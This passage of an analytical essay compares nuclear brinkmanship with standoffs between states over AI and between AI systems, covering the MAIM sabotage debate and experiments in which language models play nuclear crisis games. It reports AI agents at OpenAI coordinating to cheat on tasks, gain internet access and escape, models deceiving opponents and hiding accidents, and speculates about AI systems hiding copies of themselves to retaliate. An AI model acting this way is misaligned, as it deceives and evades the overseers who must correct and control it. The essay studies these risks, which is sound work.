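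War between such agents would not be a bargaining failure, because there would be no agreement they both preferred to war, though it might be just as terrible for the people caught up in it. Clifton considers such extremes unlikely. Unforgiving agents, which would rather punish an opponent forever than accept less than they want, are another extreme. Milder spite or a taste for risk is more plausible, and either would make all the other causes worse by leaving fewer deals that both sides would accept.

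The nuclear record offers little guidance on spite, because spite did not bring the two governments close to war in 1962. AI systems might become spiteful if developers selected those that scored best *relative* to their opponents, since harming an opponent would improve a system's relative score. They might also mistake ordinary human errors, such as assuming that one side's gain is always the other's loss, for a wish to harm. Whether AI systems turn out more or less spiteful than people depends on choices developers have yet to make, since avoiding such training could make the systems less spiteful.

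### When one side is human

Goldstein considers war between humanity and AI systems with conflicting goals and roughly human-level power. Copy inspection would help less here, because people could examine an AI system's code but could not offer their own minds for inspection in return.

Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war. They would have no earlier wars to learn from, AI benchmark scores are weak evidence of military strength, and humans might not take AI systems seriously as opponents. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Humans who are certain of victory would expect to get 80% of its original value by fighting. If the AI systems give themselves a 30% chance of winning, they would expect 24%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so no division can satisfy both sides.

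Overconfidence about who would win is more likely to start a limited war than one that both sides know would be ruinous. If war would destroy 90% of the prize, two sides that were both certain of victory would each expect to gain only 10% of it, which leaves plenty of room for a deal.

Some likely disputes would also be over things that shift the balance of power. Humans might want an off-switch, and AI systems might want the right to improve themselves. Any compromise on either would make one side stronger in the next negotiation, so a concession may not bring lasting peace.

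Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies can hold back at obvious boundaries, such as a river or the first use of nuclear weapons, when each expects the other to do the same. In one of Goldstein's examples, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. AI systems might have no cities or civilians to spare in exchange for human ones, and their data centres might be inside human cities.

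Fearon doubts that a few states would fail to coordinate in a game like this if they could talk, and humans and AI systems could talk. But they would still need equivalents to exchange. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers. Other proposals include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting their growth, and increasing trade between the two sides. The lack of boundaries seems to be a disadvantage compared with wars between states, but planning could reduce it.

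The table compares each cause with its strength between two nuclear states.

| Cause | What could weaken it | What could strengthen it | Likely direction with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Inspecting copies, conditional disclosure | Fake copies, unfamiliar opponents | Weaker if inspection can be trusted; otherwise little change, or stronger with humans on one side |
| Commitment problems | Successors built to honour treaties | Sudden jumps in capability | Stronger at first, perhaps much weaker later |
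| Incompatible commitments | Safe Pareto improvements | Binding demands made before learning the other side's | Stronger |
| Different fairness rules or starting beliefs | Coordination between developers, shared evidence | Separate development | Uncertain, possibly stronger |
| Preferences that make conflict cheap | Avoiding training that rewards harm to opponents | Selection on relative scores | Depends on training |
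| No shared limits on war | Agreed equivalents for cities and civilians | Few similarities between the sides | Stronger between humans and AI |

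## How the conditions of a standoff between AI systems differ

In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev each faced one main opponent, had days to think and expected a nuclear strike to bring retaliation. A standoff involving AI could differ in all three respects. The parties may be states in a dispute over AI, with people making the decisions as they did in 1962, or they may be AI systems that make demands and threats themselves. This difference matters because nearly all writing on deterrence is about states, and its conclusions may not hold for AI systems.

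### Second-strike capability between states

Many people credit second-strike capability with preventing nuclear war. If a state can retaliate after any attack, its rivals gain little by striking first, and it doesn't have to rush to launch. AI would remove this protection if it let one state destroy all of another's nuclear weapons in a single strike.

Fearon thinks this is unlikely. In an essay for the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that the attacker would have to deal with submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them. Even if each of 1,000 independent steps worked 99.9% of the time, the attack would succeed only 37% of the time.

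The defender can also make the task harder by using decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks and choosing between plans with a coin toss, whose result no realistic amount of intelligence could predict. Even a perfect missile shield would not remove the threat, since a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's country. Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could control the minds of enemy commanders, but a nuclear first strike would then not be the main worry.

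This argument that states will keep their second-strike capability is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out nuclear crises. Fearon, like Powell, compares such a crisis to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, and AI would not stop states from bidding. Leaders might also misjudge their own safety. Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that fear of a rival's disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is technically infeasible. For states, AI therefore probably raises the nuclear risk somewhat, mainly by making leaders doubt a second-strike capability they still have.

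### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known proposal for deterrence over AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to fear that a rival with sole access to superintelligence could dominate them. States would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that came close to building it, escalating from covert action and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. If every state expected this, none would rush to build superintelligence. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attacker can expect to be destroyed in return.

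Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would stop an AI project before it finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Nuclear deterrence works best when both sides' weapons can survive an attack, but MAIM needs both sides' AI projects to remain vulnerable, so it is not a form of second-strike capability. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects.

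Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective and finds that AI lacks or may lack each of them. The table pairs each objection with an answer from the proposal's defenders.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Defenders' answer |
|---|---|---|
| An attack crosses an obvious line | Progress is gradual, with no such line | Fully automated AI research could be the line, and vague lines can also deter |
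| The victim sees the attack coming | Projects may be hidden or hard to judge | Spying works now, and inspections could help later |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the attacker | Sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it |
| The ability to retaliate survives | Unclear | MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
| Retaliation almost always works | Sabotage may fail, and owners can rebuild | Data centres and chip supplies are very exposed |
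| Weapons do not launch themselves | AI systems might escape control | This gives rivals another reason to intervene |
| Both sides understand all this | They do not yet | Ideas change, as they did about nuclear weapons |

The weakest answer concerns whether sabotage works. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In exercises where players represented the United States and China, sabotage slowed both sides, but the essay reports no case of it halting AI development. A state that expected to gain world dominance might put up with delays. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten other targets as well, which would be much more likely to lead to war.

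Critics at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, add that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make racing more expensive and push states towards less alarming methods, and that a state that pressed on anyway would reveal its intentions. This is a fair answer if the aim is to gain time, but the rival must still decide whether to attack a determined, nuclear-armed opponent.

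Each side could also misread what the other is building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 surprised senior American officials, partly because better algorithms had reduced the need for the chips and data centres that spies can count. A state that misses a breakthrough may let its rival win outright, while one that wrongly believes its rival has made a breakthrough may attack a harmless data centre, much as a nuclear state might act on a false alarm.

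Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. In defending the proposal this way, they also concede that the situation is dangerous, and they write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not adopt cooperative measures. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a game-theory paper from RAND, reaches a similar result. In its basic game, the United States and China would grow most by cooperating, yet they end up sabotaging each other, and the option of a preemptive strike makes matters worse.

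In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney, one of the critics, estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. He multiplies three estimates: a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would carry out effective sabotage if it expected this, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. But Delaney counts sabotage as effective only if it causes a six-month delay, so the first two estimates already imply a 42% chance of such a delay. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. The other 17% is the chance that it suffers serious attacks and refuses to back down, which is the most dangerous outcome.

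Other RAND researchers propose resilience as a source of stability. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience is closer to the logic of a second strike, because a state that could survive a rival's lead would have less need to attack. Critics and defenders broadly agree that, without such measures, a standoff over AI projects looks less stable than a nuclear one, though their evidence is nearly all theoretical.

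### Retaliation between AI systems

Suppose now that the AI systems themselves are the parties. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a case in which the first powerful system wants to disable all later ones. Let *A* be the time it needs to prepare an attack, *D* the time a rival needs to prepare a defence, and *L* the rival's lag in development. The first system succeeds if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

If an attack takes ten days to prepare and a defence takes six, a rival three days behind is safe but one five days behind is not. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrations, someone who expects a lag of months but attack and defence times of days should give the first system at least a 92% chance of winning. Nobody knows the real lag or the real attack and defence times. They note that cyberattack tends to be easier than defence when both sides invest little, but that the advantage may pass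 to the defender as investment grows.

In this model, a rival can block the attack but cannot retaliate. Outside the model, an AI system might gain a second-strike capability by hiding copies of itself on many computers. The surviving copies would also need some way to harm the attacker, such as control of weapons, that the attacker could not disable first. To be deterred, the attacker would have to know about this capability in advance, but revealing it might show the attacker what to destroy.

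The first powerful AI systems will probably run in a few large data centres, which would make them vulnerable to a first strike, like bombers parked on a runway rather than submarines at sea. If they couldn't retaliate after such a strike, the risk of a surprise attack between them would be higher, at least early on, though this is quite uncertain. The kind of danger would also change, because brinkmanship requires two sides that can badly hurt each other. There may be no standoff at all if one system can simply disable the other.

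### Time to decide

The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, while AI systems could exchange threats in seconds. Speed alone may not make a standoff more dangerous. By Nalebuff's reasoning, the total risk that two sides run does not depend on how quickly the danger grows, as long as they know how quickly it grows. AI systems would also think faster than people. One that reasoned 10,000 times as fast could do thirteen days' worth of human thinking in under two minutes.

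Thinking faster would not make evidence arrive any sooner. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, even a much faster thinker would have had to wait several minutes to learn whether the missiles were real. If it had feared that its opponent would act in the meantime, it might have acted first.

Whether the systems' speed raises the risk of bargaining failure depends on the type of dispute. In a cyber conflict, it would raise the risk, because an attack could do its damage before either system found out what the other intended. In a dispute over territory or money, where nothing irreversible happens for days, quick reasoning could help by letting the systems examine many more possible settlements than Kennedy's advisers did.

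Speed also makes it harder to keep people involved. A government could require its AI system to wait for human approval before any serious step, but it would worry about a rival whose system did not wait. The two governments would need an agreement to slow both systems down and a way to check that neither was cheating.

### Many copies, few designs

Nine states have nuclear weapons, so 36 pairs of them could come into conflict. A hundred independent AI systems would make 4,950 pairs, and the risk would be far higher if each pair were as likely to fight as two nuclear states. But many AI systems would be copies, and a thousand copies of one model working for the same government are more like one party than a thousand. There are far fewer separate designs than systems. According to AI Frontiers, at least a dozen American companies were developing the most advanced models in 2025, with more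 in Europe and China.

Copies can fail together. Suppose ten standoffs are under way and each has a 1% chance of ending in disaster.

| | At least one disaster | All ten end in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated systems at work | 9.6% | Practically zero |
| One flaw, shared by all, decides every case | 1% | 1% |

Both rows have the same average number of disasters, 0.1. Shared flaws make it less likely that anything goes wrong, but when something does, ten disasters happen instead of one. The second row is worse if humanity could recover from one disaster but not from ten, and much better if a single disaster would end civilization.

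Copies are also bad at checking each other's work. In 1979, satellites and radars could correct a faulty display because they did not have the same fault. Two unrelated AI reviewers that each accept 1% of false alarms will both accept one in 10,000, while two copies with the same blind spot will both accept about one in 100.

Similarity could make agreement easier, though. Systems with the same training may apply the same rule of fairness and interpret each other's threats more easily, which would reduce two of the problems that Torges describes. In the game of Chicken, two exact copies that know they will choose alike should swerve, because both swerving is worth 3 to each and both daring is worth −9.

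AI systems built by rival states might lose the similarities that help them agree. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states trying to deter one another will want AI systems that strongly favour their own side and police the other. Training the systems for such loyalty would make them less alike in the respects that help them agree.

Systems might also reach agreements at people's expense. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an article marking a year since the book of the same name, describes how groups of AI agents at OpenAI coordinated in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and gain internet access. Similarity between systems probably makes ordinary bargaining failures rarer but the worst outcomes more severe, so it is unclear whether it raises or lowers the overall risk.

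### Months instead of years

The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union tested one. The gaps in AI are much shorter. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is about six months behind the United States, and Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that decisions by AI companies were changing the competitive balance within weeks and months. AI capabilities have also advanced quickly. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents learned to handle programming tasks lasting hours in 2025, and by March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack at the level of a nation state.

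How much a six-month lead matters depends on the rate of progress. If a measure of capability doubles every year, a system six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable. If AI begins to automate its own development and the measure doubles every two months, the same lead makes the system eight times as capable. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay makes this point in defence of MAIM.

Rapid change makes commitment problems worse and so strengthens the motive to attack early. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. The nuclear precedents are mixed. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, but the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its four years as the only nuclear power.

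Military power may change more slowly than AI does. Fearon stresses that even a brilliant weapon design requires factories, production decisions and soldiers who know how to use it, and that even a huge economic lead would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state. Leaders who accept this have less reason to panic about a rival's new model. The argument applies less to hacking, which needs no factories. A state could also restore the balance by stealing a rival's model, which would let it catch up at once, though it may have fewer chips to run the model on.

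Researchers disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Brundage thinks speed leads companies and governments to cut corners. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Her argument depends heavily on openness, but a state that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide its progress.

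Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model suggests another danger for AI systems. Suppose an attack takes 60 days to prepare, a defence takes 40 and the second system is ten days behind. The second system is safe because its defence is ready on day 50, before the attack. If both systems work ten times as fast, the attack takes six days and the defence four, but the lag is still ten days if it depends on when human developers finished each system. The defence is then ready on day 14, after the attack, so the first system wins. Faster AI therefore makes a given lead more decisive even when it helps attackers and defenders equally. A quicker pace almost certainly raises the risk of conflict, both between states and between AI systems, though nobody can say by how much.

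### Learned restraint

Nuclear states learned caution slowly, often after a crisis. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis and 18 years after Hiroshima. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable. A taboo on using nuclear weapons grew stronger with each war that nuclear states fought without them. Such restraint can also weaken. The United States later left the treaty, and Fearon notes that worries about American missile defences seem to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

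AI systems in a standoff could draw on what people learned from earlier ones. Their training data include histories of the Cuban missile crisis, arms control agreements and decades of arguments against using nuclear weapons. A system could know far more about past crises than Kennedy did. But the training data also include Schelling's advice on how to frighten an opponent, and a system can describe a taboo accurately without giving it any weight in its own decisions. Whether current models show restraint has to be tested in experiments.

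The nuclear taboo also may not cover the weapons that AI systems would use. States already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal. They do have a norm against firing missiles at another country's data centres, and Wildeford and Delaney count it as an obstacle to MAIM, because the threat of such strikes is credible only if governments come to see them as legitimate. Supporters of MAIM expect norms to shift in that direction, which would replace an existing restraint with an untested form of deterrence.

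AI systems could learn from a scare much faster than governments, because a developer can pass one lesson to every copy in a single update. But the developer must first admit that something went wrong. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that OpenAI did not begin to explain its agents' escape until the end of July 2026, although the trouble had started in May, and that the first announcements understated what had happened.

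Rivals would also have less time to learn each other's limits than the superpowers did. If a new model replaces the old one every few months, what opponents learned about the old one may no longer apply. *Against racing to AGI* similarly predicts that any deterrence over AI will be temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving. The first serious standoffs between AI systems would therefore probably resemble the US-Soviet standoff in 1962 more than in 1985, with well-read but inexperienced parties.

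### Human overseers and the fear of death

People stopped several of the nuclear near misses, so human oversight should lower the risk, but only if the overseers have reliable information. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) recounts an incident that CNN had reported. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

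Biddle's headline overstates the evidence, since intercepting a ship need not lead to war. But the model was under direct human supervision throughout, and its mistake still led to military preparations. Petrov had reasons for doubt that did not come from the faulty system, whereas an overseer who gets all their information through AI may have nothing to check it against.

Overseers also bring human fears into the decision. Kennedy and Khrushchev expected that a nuclear war might kill them and their families. An AI system might not mind its own destruction, or might expect to survive as a copy elsewhere. In the starting case for Powell's formula, a leader who valued disaster at −990 should accept at most a 1% risk of it. A system with safe backups and little concern for the people caught in the war might value disaster at −90, which would raise the limit to 10%.

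Fearless systems would not always be more dangerous, because fear of death can also cause a first strike, as with Schelling's householder and burglar. A system that was content to be destroyed would not need to strike first. A fearless system could also try to avoid war because it cared about people, or about goals that a war would ruin.

AI systems may care about their survival. The agents at OpenAI reportedly investigated their own mortality, and some sacrificed themselves. A system that expects its developer to replace it soon might see little point in waiting for a better deal, even if it would never risk a war to save itself.

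## Experiments with AI models in simulated crises and negotiations

Researchers have tested AI models' restraint by having them play a nuclear state in a simulated crisis, with widely varying results. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers in one experiment and in at least 93% of its runs in another. The details of each game therefore matter at least as much as the rate of nuclear use.

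### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has far more nuclear warheads and the other has a much larger army.

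Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, and then chooses a public signal and an action, which may differ from the signal. Both sides choose at the same time. The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender through diplomatic protest, conventional war and limited nuclear strikes to an all-out nuclear attack. The side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game.

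Any nuclear move, even an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration, carries a 5–15% chance of an accident. The accident replaces the chosen move with a move one to three steps more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knows it was unintended.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with a limited nuclear strike or a more extreme move | 86% | 79% | 64% |
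| Games with a threat to destroy cities, or worse | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games with an all-out nuclear attack | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that matched the public signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike, which is the source of the widely reported figure that AI models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. That figure may be a little too high, because Payne counts every move at or above that level as use, and two of the higher moves are only threats against cities.

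Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, on the fourth turn. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move and an accident raised it to the maximum. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents could only make a move more aggressive and that Payne's totals include these accidental escalations. It also notes that no more than 11% of any model's moves reached the level of a nuclear strike, which sounds much less alarming than 95% of games.

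Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model picked any of them in about 650 choices. The mildest move any model made was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

The models also deceived each other. Claude's actions matched its announcements in 84% of its low-level moves, but went further than announced in 60–70% of its more serious ones. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt. Gemini was unreliable at every level, and in its private reasoning it described its unpredictability as a tool.

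Threats seldom made an opponent back down. The models issued 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. The rate was 25% after nuclear moves of every kind, including signals. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) wrongly gave this as the rate after nuclear use. After moves at the level of a strike or higher, the rate was 18% in Payne's main text and 14% in an appendix. Payne concludes that threats provoke escalation more often than compliance. Supporting that conclusion requires comparing these rates with how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, since threats may have had little effect.

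The models' handling of accidents may be more relevant to real standoffs. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, and although the models were prompted to consider telling the opponent, none did. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Systems that never admit an accident would lose a safeguard like the American apology to the submarine B-59 in 1962. However, an opponent might not believe the admission, because a deliberate attacker could also claim an accident.

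### Deadlines

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline other than the general 40-turn limit, and 12 had a deadline between turns 12 and 20, though half of those 12 ended well before it. The deadlines greatly changed how GPT-5.2 played. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and reached the level of a nuclear strike in 17% of its games. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and reached that level in all eight. When it played itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

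In one game, the two states competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory on turn 15 would get them all. GPT-5.2 was behind when that turn came. It reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training on human feedback, in which the developer trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Such training may set a high threshold for escalation rather than rule it out. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

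The games with deadlines also had different stories, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of time. The leader read in one briefing that failure to strike first meant certain destruction, and in another that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges this problem but replies that each model behaved consistently across scenarios. The mineral contest supports him, since GPT-5.2 escalated there without any threat to its state's survival. Deadlines therefore probably matter, but 12 games are too few to show by how much. An AI system would face a deadline if it expected to be replaced or overtaken soon.

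### Earlier and larger experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five older models run invented nations. A Stanford HAI policy brief on the experiment, *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear use. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback. This suggests that such training reduces escalation, though one model is weak evidence.

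The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the scenario. Payne's study lacks such a comparison with humans, but this wargame doesn't provide a human baseline for nuclear use because it included no nuclear options.

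Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists and varied which country the model was advising. The models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

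Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Answers often changed between runs, with all five runs giving the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

These rates are much lower than Payne's partly because they count choices instead of games, and a long crisis gives models many chances to strike. An average game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns, and two models chose each turn, making about 31 choices in all. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one.

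The rest of the gap must come from the design of the games. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision, with no opponent to respond and nothing to win. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a state called Alpha in the last round of a contest with a rival state. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, launching them guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 recommended launching them in nearly every run, even when Alpha was certain to win without them.

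| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 did | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Chose nuclear use in a single answer | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Reached the level of a nuclear strike during a game | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Reached the level of a nuclear strike during a game | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Launched against an opponent that could not retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

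Touchent's experiment shows how sensitive some models are to wording, although it is not a standoff, because the opponent cannot threaten anything comparable. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the English-prompt rate to 93%. When the instruction asked for Japanese analysis instead, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37%.

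When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often mentioned moral costs and the loss of life, neither of which appeared in the prompt. Five of the other models launched in most runs regardless of language. Touchent concludes that language affects only some of the models that already hesitate.

Across the eight models in the benchmark, nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. For example, models advising China often cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

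All these results come from models of about GPT-5.2's generation or older. Payne expected newer versions to replace the models in his tournament quickly, and the newer versions may behave differently.

### Why the models escalate

Payne's rules reward escalation. Any territory one side gains, the other loses, and the more aggressive move gains more. Threats against cities carry much less weight until one side has crossed the nuclear threshold. Nuclear fighting wears down both sides' forces, but a victory through a nuclear strike still counts as a victory.

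Under such rules, a model playing only to win should accept almost any risk. If losing a nuclear war counts the same as losing by backing down, *B* and *D* in Powell's formula are equal, and the largest risk worth running is 100%. Such a game also can't end in bargaining failure as this theory defines it, because no settlement would leave both sides better off than fighting for victory. The game can measure whether a model holds back for reasons that don't affect its score, and GPT-5.2 did so until it faced a deadline.

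*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a small experiment that fits this explanation. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear states and let them describe their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, that side also had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

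League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's games, theirs let players choose their moves freely and set no goals, and they say they can't tell which difference mattered. If the lack of goals was the main cause, their results are only partly reassuring, because a government or company that sends an AI system into a dispute will presumably give it goals.

Another explanation is the text that models are trained on. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would learn a distorted account of how leaders decide.

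Panda and Reddie's main objection is that games between AI models provide evidence about AI models, not about human crises. This objection has less force for a comparison with standoffs between AI systems, which requires evidence about AI models. But the results may not apply to a future standoff, because the systems involved will have different training, different instructions and probably much greater abilities.

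Payne anticipates the criticism that his Cold War setting steered the models' behaviour. He replies that some historical grounding is useful, that each model played both sides, and that the same briefings produced very different behaviour in different models. These differences show that the briefings did not dictate the outcome, but the briefings could still have pushed all three models towards war.

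These games also have no real casualties, which may affect the models' choices. Human players, too, behave more aggressively in games than they might in office. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Refusal is a form of restraint, so an experiment designed to avoid it will make the models look less restrained than they would be in ordinary use.

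The models could still be unsafe in a real crisis. Someone who wanted advice on a nuclear strike could use the same framing, and a model that mistook a real crisis for a simulation might act as it does in simulations. Payne also suggests that the human record may be misleading, because crises between great powers may never have put enough pressure on the nuclear taboo to break it.

### Ordinary bargaining

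In a negotiation experiment, researchers can set each side's limits in advance, so when talks fail they know whether a deal acceptable to both sides existed. They can seldom judge this as clearly in a wargame.

In 2025, researchers at MIT held a large competition in which people submitted written instructions for AI agents that negotiated with one another. The researchers used another model, GPT-4.5, to score the instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that warmth was crucial to success. It compares this result with the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which the best performers were "nice" strategies that never betrayed a partner first.

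Dominant agents got a larger share of the value in the deals they made, but dominance had no significant effect on other outcomes. The share alone can be a misleading measure of success. An agent that takes $60 of every $100 but closes only 80% of its deals averages $48 per negotiation, while one that takes $52 and closes 95% averages $49.40. In a standoff the difference would be much larger, because a failed deal would do far more harm than a lost sale.

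Payne and a colleague had earlier run tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Across nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this greatly reduced their payoffs, and Anthropic's adapted to the opponent. Payne sees similar tendencies in the nuclear games, which used newer models. This is some evidence of lasting dispositions, but GPT-5.2's response to deadlines shows that circumstances can easily override them.

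The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues also included 25 arms control scenarios, in which a model had to say whether a state should cooperate with an agreement. GLM, a Chinese model, rejected cooperation in 72% of its answers and Gemini in 69%, while GPT-5.2 favored it in 56%. Claude never chose nuclear use in the crisis scenarios, yet it rejected cooperation on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

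These refusals do not show that the models opposed a deal, because they could answer only yes or no. When the researchers repeated a few of the arms control questions with "none of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The models might have accepted the agreements they rejected if these had included inspections or matching cuts. Limited options also weaken the evidence from Payne's games, in which the models made no concessions. They could withdraw or surrender, but they had no option to offer a concession in return for one.

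Experiments on threats between bargaining agents have been less realistic. Oesterheld and colleagues' tests of surrogate goals did not measure how often two agents carry out threats that both would rather have avoided, which is the rate needed for a comparison with nuclear crises.

### Measuring the risk per standoff

The rate of nuclear use in a simulation depends on which scenarios the researchers chose. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike in all eight of its games with a deadline and in one of the six without (17%), or 64% overall. If one real standoff in ten had a deadline, and the model behaved as it did in the games, the rate would be about 25% (0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 100%). Payne chose his scenarios to test different pressures, not to represent real crises, so neither the 64% nor the 25% is an estimate of the chance that a standoff ends in war.

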